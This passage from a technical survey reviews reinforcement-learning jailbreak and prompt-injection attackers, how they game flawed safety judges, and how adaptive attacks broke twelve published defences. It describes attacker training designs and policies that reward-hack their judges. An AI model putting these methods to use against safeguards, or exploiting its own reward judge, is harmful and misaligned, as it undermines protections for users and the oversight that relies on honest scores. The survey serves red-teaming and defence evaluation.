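Plain GRPO, which divides credit equally, accounted for 43 of the 56 points gained, and dividing the credit better added about 13. That improvement cut the failure rate almost in half, from 27.6% to 15.0%. It helped most against gpt-oss-20b, the hardest of the three targets for plain GRPO, where average success rose from 65.1% to 81.3%.

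Some of the 13 points may have other causes. TRACE uses statistics on successful conversations from an earlier GRPO run against the same target, while the plain GRPO attacker did not have these statistics. The error estimates He and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper cover the choice of test requests and randomness at run time, but not variation between training runs, so a difference of three or four points could be partly due to chance. The refusal penalty also made attackers less successful against models they had not trained on.

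It's also unclear whether TRACE attackers react better than those trained with plain GRPO. The GRPO attackers often drifted towards harmless questions late in failed conversations, which He and colleagues attribute to the target's refusals and safety warnings. TRACE reduced this drift, perhaps because its attackers respond more skilfully to refusals or perhaps just because refusals affect them less. Showing the attackers a different target's replies would help distinguish these explanations, but He and colleagues report no such test.

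*MJ* divides credit without deleting anything, because its judge scores every reply. A turn's credit depends on the score of its own reply and on the scores that follow:

Âₜ = w₁ × (rₜ − mean) / sd + w₂ × (Rₜ₊₁ − mean) / sd

Here rₜ is the score of the reply at turn *t*, and Rₜ₊₁ is the sum of all later scores. Each mean and standard deviation is calculated across the group for the same quantity at the same turn. One version of MJ fixes the two weights in advance, and another computes them from the spread of scores in the group.

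Suppose one conversation scores 0.8 and then 0, while another scores 0 both times. If GRPO compared their totals, both messages in the first conversation would get an advantage of 1, although the second message scored no higher than the other conversation's second message. MJ compares messages at the same turn, so it gives the first message an advantage of 1 and the second 0. However, by turn 3, two conversations may have little in common except the original request, so a message that follows a good opening will look better than the same message after a bad one.

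With three conversations of up to five turns per request, and any harmful reply counting as a success, the two versions of MJ averaged success rates of 98.26% and 97.88% over four targets. The open-loop attacker SEMA reached 86.58%. TROJail, an earlier closed-loop attacker that combines equal credit with hand-designed bonuses for individual turns, reached 86.23%. MJ's lead over SEMA nearly disappeared when only the last reply of a single conversation counted. Against the model MJ had trained on, MJ then succeeded on 71.4% of requests and SEMA on 71.1%. This measure understates MJ's success because MJ keeps talking after it has succeeded, but the result shows that equal credit can produce an attacker that does just as well on the last reply.

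### When every conversation fails

Methods that redistribute credit have none to redistribute when every conversation in a group fails. TRACE also needs successful conversations to establish which messages are normal at each turn. This reliance on successful conversations may explain TRACE's poor results against GPT-6-Astra in the SEMA-Auto experiments, where Feng and colleagues measured single-try success rates of 4.2% on AdvBench and 3.8% on HarmBench.

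Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, looked for a way to keep a policy learning when successes are this rare. Their policy writes a general strategy, which a second model applies to each harmful request. The policy doesn't hold a conversation or read replies. A program first checks that the strategy differs from earlier ones and that the rewritten message still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the attempt ends there with a penalty, which avoids the work of judging it.

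The other device is a deliberately weakened copy of the target. An attempt that passes the checks earns

- 0 if the copy refuses,
- 1 if the copy complies but the target refuses,
- 2 if both comply.

Attempts that all fail against the real target can therefore still earn different rewards. Yin and colleagues similarly used a series of easier targets, but here the easier target is a version of the real one.

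The copy has to be weak enough to comply sometimes, but similar enough to the target for its compliance to be informative. Liu and colleagues weakened the target in stages by training it on more and more harmful material. They looked for cases where one version complied with an attack that a weaker version refused, which suggests that the versions no longer fail in a consistent order. They chose the last version before such cases became common.

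On requests not used in training, AUTO-RT's best 100 strategies succeeded 56.4% of the time against Vicuna-7B, compared with 32.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is much harder to jailbreak, the rates were 13.5% and 0.5%. Across their experiments, Liu and colleagues report success rates 16.63% higher than those of existing methods. They picked the 100 strategies by their success on the test requests, which somewhat inflates all these rates. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same advantage, but still almost never succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Making the weakened copy requires the target's weights, so an attacker facing a closed model would need a substitute model.

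### Learning when to stop

Reacting to a reply includes recognising when there is nothing left to ask for. In TRACE, a judge scores each reply at run time and ends the conversation when the score is high enough. In SEMA-Auto, the policy itself chooses whether to continue or stop at each turn after the first, before writing another message, so no run-time judge is needed.

Feng and colleagues found that a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning loses the ability to make this choice, a failure they call decision collapse. Within one or two updates, the policy either always stopped after its first message or never stopped at all, and it didn't recover. Runs that differed only in random seed collapsed in opposite directions. Neither penalising long conversations nor rewarding correct decisions reliably prevented the collapse.

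Part of the problem came from the starting model, which tended to stop after refusals and to continue after the target had complied but added a disclaimer. GRPO made this worse because it calculates a conversation's advantage relative to the rest of the group, while the right moment to stop depends only on the target's latest reply. A policy that correctly stops after a harmful answer still gets a negative advantage if the other conversations scored higher, so the update discourages stopping.

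Once the policy has almost ceased to stop, reinforcement learning can hardly bring the choice back, because it learns only from choices that the policy samples. If the policy stops with probability *p*, the expected push towards stopping is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. A larger reward for stopping doesn't help if no conversation in the group contains a stop.

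SEMA-Auto therefore teaches the decision by supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer. The attacker first trains on conversations with the correct decisions marked. During reinforcement learning, a scoring model continues to label each decision, and training minimises

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + α × decision loss

When stopping is correct, the decision loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the policy's probability of stopping. The loss pushes the policy towards stopping with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, so the push is strongest when *p* is close to zero, where reinforcement learning has almost no effect.

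On a test set with equal numbers of stop and continue cases, a policy trained with plain GRPO decided correctly 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Adding the decision loss raised this to as much as 92.1%. It also raised the attack success rate at every weight α that Feng and colleagues tried. In the earlier two-defence example, stopping at the first success saved queries without succeeding on more requests. Here it can also raise the success rate, because the judge scores only the final reply, and an attacker that continues after a success may push the target back into refusing.

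Over five targets on AdvBench, SEMA-Auto averaged 82.6% success on one try, compared with 74.5% for SEMA and 53.5% for TRACE. It used 2.7 turns on average, while SEMA always uses seven. It used more turns against harder targets, from 2.7 against Qwen2.5-3B to 6.3 against Gemini-3.5-Flash. An attacker that repeated itself until something worked would show the same pattern, so the longer conversations don't prove that SEMA-Auto chose better messages.

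### Rewards that favour early success

A policy that usually succeeds with its first message gets little practice at reacting. This complicates the results of Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, a separate team from the one behind SEMA. Their attacker has to state its reading of the target before it acts. At each turn it writes an analysis *n* of the target's last reply, names a persuasion technique *c*, and writes a message *m*. Only the message goes to the target. With *h* for the request and the conversation so far, the policy is

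π(n, c, m | h) = π(n | h) × π(c | h, n) × π(m | h, n, c)

The analysis is meant to track whether the target has recognised an earlier message as an attempt at persuasion. This is a hidden state of the target, and the analysis tracks it in words, as Bayes' rule would with probabilities. Because the analysis comes before the choice of technique, the choice can depend on it, but the format doesn't ensure that the analysis is accurate.

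PsychJail averaged 87.29% over four targets, barely ahead of TROJail's 86.23%. The comparison may be unfair to PsychJail, because TROJail may have had three tries per request and PsychJail only one. *MJ* reports the same TROJail average as the result of three tries, while Feng and colleagues report about as many turns for PsychJail as one conversation per request would produce.

However large PsychJail's lead really is, reading the target's replies can explain only a small part of its success. Its first message, sent before there was any reply to read, succeeded on 63 to 71% of requests, depending on the target. That is between two thirds and five sixths of all its successes.

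The reward encourages this. Apart from points for correct formatting, a conversation earns the highest value of

sₜ / t

where sₜ is the judge's score at turn *t*. A full success is worth 1 on the first turn but only 0.5 on the second. A two-turn approach that always worked would earn less than a first message that worked 55% of the time. All turns then share the resulting advantage equally, as in plain GRPO.

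The ablation doesn't show whether the analysis helps, because none of the four variants that Feng and colleagues tested removes only the analysis. When they stopped requiring a well-formed analysis at every turn before a success could earn reward, average success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 92.99% to 87.71%, but this requirement concerns the format. Removing the initial training on example conversations had a much larger effect, lowering success to 66.54%. Feng and colleagues also had two language models check whether the messages used the techniques that the attacker had named, and both agreed that they did in 85.7% of cases. The named technique is therefore a fairly reliable description of the message, but this agreement is little evidence that the attacker had read the target correctly.

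MJ has a milder version of the same incentive. It adds up the scores of all replies, so a conversation that succeeds early and keeps getting harmful answers earns more than one that succeeds at the end. In its successful attacks, the first harmful reply came at turn 1.67 on average, against 3.06 for SEMA.

The definition of success had a similar effect in SEMA-Auto, whose decision loss counts a reply as a success when its score passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the trained attacker used 1.02 turns on average, so it was practically single-message. At 0.95 it used 2.47. The final score on validation requests stayed between 0.919 and 0.937 across all the thresholds tried. A paper can thus describe an attacker as closed-loop and multi-turn even though a lower threshold would have trained it to usually send only one message.

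### Design choices and what the agent observes

Mohammedalamen and colleagues took a much simpler attacker, based on Chen and colleagues' prompt-rewriting agent, and varied its design one piece at a time. In their abstract, they name graded ("dense") rewards and long episodes as the main drivers of success. An episode here is a series of rewrites, after which everything resets.

The results support this only in part. On targets without filters, the success rates were:

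| Target | Unmodified requests | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

For both Llama models, the 95% confidence intervals of the two rewards overlap. For Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya, the intervals are well apart and the all-or-nothing reward does better. The main evidence for graded rewards is their advantage, mentioned earlier, on targets with filters. The definition of the graded reward is also somewhat unclear. It measures similarity to a reference answer, but the main text describes an average over several questions and the appendix describes a maximum. An agent rewarded for the maximum could do well by concentrating on one easy question.

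The best episode length also depends on the target. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared episodes of 5 to 50 steps. Longer episodes worked better against the Llama models, five steps worked best against Qwen3-4B, and length made little difference against Tiny-aya. More steps allow more attempts, but they also make it harder to tell which step earned the reward. If a target can be jailbroken quickly, the extra steps may only add that difficulty.

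The agent also did worse on every target when it had ten kinds of rewriting to choose from instead of five, even though the ten included the original five. This is probably because it had to spread the same amount of training over more options. Training on 20 harmful questions worked better than training on 5, 50 or 520. This is surprising if more variety should teach a more general policy, but this small agent may have lacked the capacity or training time to benefit from 520 questions.

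Whether any of this concerns adaptation depends on what the agent observes, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe in two incompatible ways. In their method section, the agent receives a numerical encoding of the current prompt template, along with the step number, its previous choice and a flag marking the end of the episode. In their diagram and the appendix formula, an encoding of the target's latest reply replaces that of the template.

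If the agent sees only the template, it cannot tell a stock refusal from a hesitant one, so its choices within an episode don't respond to the target. Longer episodes then helped against the Llama models only by allowing more tries. If the agent sees the reply, it is a closed-loop policy with a very short memory, and longer episodes may also have given it more chances to react. Training two otherwise identical versions against the same targets would measure how much the agent gains from reading replies.

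## What counts as a successful attack, and how policies exploit the score

The success rates in the earlier sections count replies that a judge accepted. A tester wants to know whether the target did real harm or gave help that someone could use, but the training algorithm has access only to the judge's score.

A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge counts as a success, and a false negative is a harmful reply that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags, recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. An attacker policy can exploit only false positives, because they earn reward without a jailbreak.

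### Why training widens the gap

When a defence blocks almost every attack, the judge's false positives may be the policy's main source of reward. If every attempt in a group fails but the judge wrongly marks one as successful, GRPO reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a real success.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's flaws a policy exploits first. They used GRPO to train a small model on maths problems, with a language model's verdict as the only reward. Some of their judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. For each worthless pattern, they calculated before training

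exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that always fools the judge but appears in only 0.2% of responses earns about half a reward per step. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited its judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one that fooled the judge most reliably in only six of those runs, so a tester who looks only for a judge's worst flaw may miss the one a policy would exploit first.

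The policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries. Correct answers earned little reward on these problems, so false positives made up a larger share of it. An attacker facing a strong defence is in much the same position, because its real successes are rare.

However, a policy has to produce a pattern before training can reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model to produce the patterns, because it did so in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Without this fine-tuning, no policy exploited its judge within 300 steps. A jailbreak attacker also has to get the target to write something that the judge overrates, because the judge scores the target's reply and not the attacker's own text.

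Once a policy finds a flaw in its judge, the judge can accept far more wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, also trained small models on maths problems, with judges that saw no reference answer. The most accurate judge accepted 16% of a half-billion-parameter model's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training. A weaker judge went from accepting 45% to 99%. The model solved 33% of new problems before training. After 150 steps, it still solved 33% when trained with the most accurate judge, but only 9% when trained with the weaker one.

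The closest evidence from safety judges comes from training a defender. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for replies that Jev, a commercial judge, rated safe. Because this also rewards harmful replies that Jev wrongly rates safe, training could have increased the number that Jev confidently missed. When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that a reply was safe, that number fell in all 11 runs, according to a reference judge. When the reward was all-or-nothing, it rose in both runs. So training doesn't always increase the errors that a model could exploit, and the form of the reward can make a difference.

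### How a 5% error rate can become an 82% success rate

Suppose a target gives real harmful help on 2% of tries, and the judge flags all of it. The judge also flags 5% of harmless replies in validation. These false positives are all of one kind, such as lurid stories with nothing usable in them, and the judge flags every such story. An untrained attacker appears to succeed on 2% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.9% of tries.

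Training rewards the policy as much for a story as for real help. Stories are more common, so the policy learns to elicit them. If 80% of its tries get a story and 2% still get real help, its apparent success rate is 82%.

| Attacker | True success | Apparent success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, one try | 2% | 6.9% |
| Untrained, ten independent tries | 18.3% | 51.1% |
| Trained on the judge's score, one try | 2% | 82% |

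The judge is the same throughout, but its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 82% because the policy changes which harmless replies the judge receives. The middle row shows that extra tries inflate the apparent success rate even without training, since one false positive is enough to count a request as broken.

### How different scores fail

Mohammedalamen and colleagues used similarity to a reference answer both to reward their agent and to measure its success. They counted a reply as a success if its similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match, and it contained no refusal word from a fixed list.

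Similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. Llama-3.2-1B refused most unmodified harmful requests, yet its replies had an average similarity of 0.58, which the trained attacker raised only to 0.63. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that some of the reference answers may be refusals, which can inflate the success rate. A target that politely declines without using a listed word could then count as jailbroken. Their all-or-nothing reward used the same 0.7 threshold as their success measure, so anything the agent learned to exploit in training would also raise the reported result.

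An attacker that can see output probabilities can instead use the probability that the target will produce a particular string as its score, which gives it partial credit before it succeeds. Nasr and colleagues used such a score to train an attacker against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, and the attacker learned to repeat a string many times. Repetition makes almost any language model more likely to continue the pattern, so the higher score gave no information about StruQ.

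Nasr and colleagues recommend reading the attacks as well as tracking the score, and they manually verified all of their attacks to make sure none relied on a flaw in the scoring. Manual checks keep false successes out of the published success rate, but they don't correct the training. A policy that relied on repetition throughout training may never have learned a real attack, so removing its false successes could make the defence look stronger than it is.

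Most jailbreak papers use a trained harm classifier or a general language model with instructions to grade. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared one classifier and three small language models on 596 replies that people had labelled. The classifier had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%. The language models had a precision of 81 to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6 to 65%. These figures imply very different success rates for the same set of replies:

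| Judge | Replies counted as successes | Multiplied by precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | 45% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 3% |

The last column shows the correction Gao recommends. It works well for the classifier, which flags too many replies, but it can't recover the harmful replies that the language models missed. Precision also changes with the attacker. In the lurid stories example, precision is 29% for the untrained attacker and 2.4% for the trained one, so testers have to measure it on replies to the attack they are evaluating.

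The language-model judges were also easy to mislead. When Gao added one refusal sentence before a harmful reply and changed nothing else, these judges reversed between 39 and 88% of their correct verdicts. A target that apologises and then complies would look robust, and an attacker trained with such a judge would get no reward for finding this weakness. Adding the refusal almost never changed the classifier's verdict, though an attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Gao tested small models without tuning their instructions, so better language-model judges may miss fewer harmful replies.

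Small validation sets can hide such problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose verdicts matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. An automatic optimiser also raised its score with that judge by filling every explanation with keywords the judge scored highly. Even so, researchers often rely on one yes-or-no verdict to decide whether an attack worked. *PISmith* (2026) trains a prompt-injection attacker and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply follows the injected instruction.

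With prompt injection, a tester can often check whether the target took a prohibited action, such as making a forbidden tool call, so a reply that merely sounds compliant gets no reward. *Learning to Inject* combines this check with a check that the target also completed the user's original task. An outside attacker may be able to observe the prohibited action but usually can't tell whether the user's task was completed, so the full reward is better suited to developers testing their own systems.

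Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which a program judged whether people's attacks had worked, and even this kind of check was sometimes wrong. Human judges ruled on appeals, but competitors have little reason to appeal an undeserved success, so appeals mostly correct successes the program missed. Results also depend on what counts as success. The competition required the target to complete both the attacker's task and the user's, while the main results count only the attacker's task.

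### Judges tested on replies to attacks

Developers usually validate safety judges on a fixed set of replies, and many report high agreement with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks change the replies in ways this validation misses. An attack can distort the target's writing, each target has its own style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

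To test this, they ran five attacks on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The simplest attack repeated the plain request. Best-of-N randomly changed characters in the prompt and tried up to 10,000 times per request. Two others searched for text to append to the prompt, one using a judge's score as feedback. In the fifth, a language model revised the prompt. A judge called StrongREJECT then scored the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. Their scale ran from 1 to 5, and grades of 3 (partial compliance) and above counted as harmful.

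Schwinn and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 replies so that half were harmful for every combination of attack and target, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

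Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict wouldn't have helped much. The chance that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one doesn't depend on the threshold, and for JailJudge on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, it was 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. It was lowest for the attack that used a judge's score as feedback. This is what we would expect if that attack had found replies that judges overrate, but a single result is weak evidence.

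The title overstates the finding somewhat. People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy over all replies would be much higher. But papers count flagged replies as successes, so errors on those replies distort published success rates the most.

It is unclear how many of the flagged replies were harmful, because the paper's figures contradict each other. It reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives these as 78% and 22% of the total, which is the wrong way round. The paper also says that the number of replies fell as the grade rose from 1 to 5, which suggests that the counts are right. If so, almost four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. The sample isn't representative of published attacks, but it includes several widely used ones.

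In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision. With 10,000 tries, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand will produce about ten false positives per request. Schwinn and colleagues therefore suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five is. The independence assumption fails for a policy that has learned to exploit one flaw in the judge, because its flagged replies are all likely to be false positives for the same reason.

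A success rate from an automatic judge is thus the share of replies the judge flagged, which may be far from the share that were harmful. Comparing attacks is risky when they produce different kinds of reply, even if the same judge scored them all. The human labels are also lenient by a tester's standards, since they measure whether the target complied, not whether its answer would work. None of the five attacks was a trained policy, so the study doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning adds to the problem.

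### Whether a second judge rules out reward hacking

Researchers often respond to this worry by scoring the final attacks with a second judge that played no part in training. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose a second judge also flags 5% of ordinary harmless replies, and a success now requires both judges to agree. The trained attacker from the example still elicits a lurid story on 80% of tries:

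| Share of stories that the second judge flags | Apparent success | True success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (independent errors) | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 42% | 2% |
| 100% (same flaw) | 82% | 2% |

The second judge's overall error rate is 5% in every row, so that figure can't tell a tester which row applies.

Real judges miss many of the same harmful replies. Jev confidently missed 30 in one of the test sets that Lee and colleagues used. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of those 30, compared with about three expected if its errors were independent of Jev's, and WildGuard missed 16. Even frontier models caught at most one of ten confident misses from the training runs. These errors are all missed harms, so they don't show whether judges also share false positives.

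*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives more direct evidence on false positives, because its four judges in effect rechecked StrongREJECT's verdicts. On the balanced set, they barely distinguished real successes from false ones. They also tended to be wrong about the same replies. On replies that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30%, and another's from 51% to 23%.

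Adding more judges runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The task had nothing to do with safety, so the exact figures may not carry over to panels that re-judge jailbreaks.

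A second check is more useful when it relies on different evidence, such as a log of the target's actions or a person's reading of the reply. But people make some of the same mistakes as models. In Gao's study, two annotators read 80 harmful replies that had fooled a judge, and in two cases a refusal at the start of the reply also misled one of the annotators. Gao found those errors only because the other annotator disagreed.

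## What adaptive attackers have shown about published defences

A common way to test a defence is to send it a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models and count how many still succeed. The argument against relying on such static tests has two premises:

1. A defence is robust only if it withstands an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.
2. A static test contains no such attacker.

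So a low ASR on a static test does not show that a defence is robust.

The second premise is true by definition. The first sets a standard, and a developer could reasonably accept a lower one, since a defence that only stops people who copy known attacks is still useful. Nasr and colleagues concede this for filters, which they consider useful but limited. The conclusion also doesn't rule out that a defence with a low static ASR may be robust, and a high static ASR still shows that a defence is weak.

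Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design. Researchers studying adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them) adopted the same standard after variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke published defences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing in that field that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

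With language models, developers also often train a defence on the same kinds of attack used in the static test. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the defence has learned to recognise those attacks. An adaptive attacker can also learn from every failed attempt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that a static defence retains nothing from the attacks it has blocked.

### Twelve defences and how they fell

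Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against four of the defences and a search attack against the other eight. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts so far, without any change to its weights.

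| Defence | How it works | Attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% ASR |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt internal states linked to harmful output | Reinforcement learning | 100% ASR |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions apart from data | Reinforcement learning | Success in every case |
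| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Above 95% ASR |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% ASR |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer replies that ignore injections | Search | 96% ASR |
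| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out injections | Search | About 90% ASR or more |
| PIGuard | Filters out injections | Search | 71% ASR |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | Search | 76% ASR, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are jailbreak defences; the rest are meant to stop prompt injection. The 80% for Data Sentinel is the target's accuracy on the attacker's task, not an attack success rate (ASR). The target was supposed to do one classification task, such as judging sentiment, and the attacker tried to make it do another, such as spotting spam, without setting off the detector. Guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it looks beside the other figures, although it is comparable to an undefended model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

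Nasr and colleagues note that the success rates cannot be compared across defences because the benchmarks and the attacker's goals differ. For StruQ, for instance, the attacker only had to make the target print a fixed phrase.

The search attack was also run on undefended models, and those results are even stronger evidence against static tests than the headline figures. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, a standard attack template had an ASR of 0% and the search attack had an ASR of 75%. With each of seven defences added, the search attack's ASR ranged from 47% to 81%, but the template's stayed at 0%, so a static test would have given all eight systems a perfect score.

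In the same comparison, some defences that fell to the adaptive attack still lowered its ASR. PIGuard lowered the search attack's ASR on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting lowered the ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without such a loss. The Spotlighting result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that prompting defences give no more robustness than the undefended model. However, the test had only 80 cases and the search attack's results vary a good deal from run to run, so some of the drop in ASR may be luck. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also give a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

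### The trained attacker

The reinforcement learning attack runs 32 five-round sessions for each case. In each round, the attacker, a language model without safety training, sends a message to the defended system and receives the reply and a score. It reflects on both before writing its next message. A session's result is its best score, and GRPO updates the attacker's weights between sessions.

That makes 160 messages per case. If a case counts as broken when any one message works, an attacker with a constant 3% chance per message would break 99% of cases without learning anything. The learning curves are the main evidence that repetition doesn't fully explain the results, because the attacker did poorly at the start of training and improved dramatically after a few rounds of interaction.

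Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed uniformly low until midway through training, when it found a handful of messages that partly got past the defence. It then quickly refined these into an attack that exploited details of how the defence worked. Scores against other defences rose gradually. Sudden improvement can mislead testers, because anyone who had stopped a little earlier would have reported that Data Sentinel had withstood the attack.

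Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker the method section of the paper describing each defence. Real attackers can get the same information about published defences by reading the paper, and under the first premise the attacker knows the design anyway. Knowing the design was not enough, because the attacker had the description of Data Sentinel from the beginning and still failed at first. The search attack on MELON gives some idea of how much this knowledge helps, since it succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of the paper and the implementation.

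A more serious objection is that the scores for all four defences depended at least partly on output probabilities, which an ordinary customer of a chatbot never sees. The results therefore don't show that this attacker would have done as well with text-only access. But other attackers have succeeded without probabilities. *PISmith* trains its attacker only on whether each attempt succeeded, and the attacker reached an 87% success rate on a single try against a smaller version of MetaSecAlign.

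The attacker was trained and tested in the same sessions, so its weights kept changing while it attacked and there was no finished policy to evaluate. Within a session it responded to the target's replies, but it also saw a score after each one, and the experiment doesn't separate what it gained from reading the replies from what it gained from training. The results are evidence about worst-case robustness, because they show that someone with this much access can find an attack that works. They don't show that a finished policy can figure out an unfamiliar defence within one conversation.

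*Learning to Inject* comes closer to separating the two, because its ablation includes an attacker with frozen weights that still received its best attempt so far and the same feedback. On a set of banking tasks, freezing the weights lowered the ASR from 97.7% to 88.3% against GPT-4.1-nano, and from 36.6% to 19.4% against the more robust GPT-5-nano. Feedback in the prompt was therefore nearly enough against GPT-4.1-nano, but training about doubled the success rate against GPT-5-nano. If that pattern holds for the twelve defences, a frozen attacker would probably have broken the weaker ones but often failed against stronger ones such as Data Sentinel.

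### Is unlimited compute a fair assumption?

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power because they want to establish whether a defence works at all before asking how hard it is to break. They argue that a limit would make it hard to separate the strength of the defence from the limitations of the attacker. They accept that some defences legitimately rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone can perform, whereas a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours delays the attacker by only a day.

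This argument is persuasive when attackers can run their own copy of the defended system, as they can with an open model and a published defence, or when thousands of people can reuse an attack that one person found, since the effort of finding it then hardly matters.

That argument is less persuasive for a closed service, where the developer can limit queries and extra GPUs don't help. A defence that forces an attacker to send ten thousand messages may be useful if the developer blocks the account after a hundred. But when the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. A limit strict enough to prevent such attacks would also affect many ordinary users.

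### When the attacker is the weak part

Adaptive tests, like static ones, can make a defence look more robust than it is. A low attack success rate shows robustness only if the attacker was capable, and training an attacker against a strong defence often fails.

*PISmith* contains a clear example. Its creators trained several attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B, all from the same four-billion-parameter model and the same 100 examples, and tested them on 13 benchmarks:

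| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best static template | 7% | – |
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker | 48% | 70% |
| *PISmith* | 87% | 100% |

When the attacker was trained with plain GRPO, mode collapse set in before the policy found anything that worked broadly, and the attacker did slightly worse on a single try than a template. A developer might have wrongly concluded from this result that the defence withstands adaptive attacks.

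*PISmith* makes two changes to GRPO. It adds a bonus for varied output, which switches on when variety falls too low and is larger when successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − r̄) / τ

whenever the average success rate r̄ is below a threshold τ. The multiplier is close to its maximum when almost everything fails and shrinks to 1 as r̄ reaches τ. With only the bonus for variety, the attacker reached 57%, and with only the multiplier it reached 9%. The multiplier needs successes to amplify, and without the bonus the policy stops producing new ones.

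The results for Circuit Breakers also depend heavily on the attacker. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a smaller attacker modelled on Nasr and colleagues' and gave it at most 15 minutes per harmful request. Against their own circuit-breaking version of Llama-3 8B, it succeeded on 38% of requests according to the HarmBench classifier, whereas Nasr and colleagues reported 100% for Circuit Breakers. The two defended models may differ, so the smaller budget might not account for the whole gap. The choice of judge mattered even more, since the success rate for the same attacks was 13% according to a judge that looked for usable instructions and 98% according to WildGuard.

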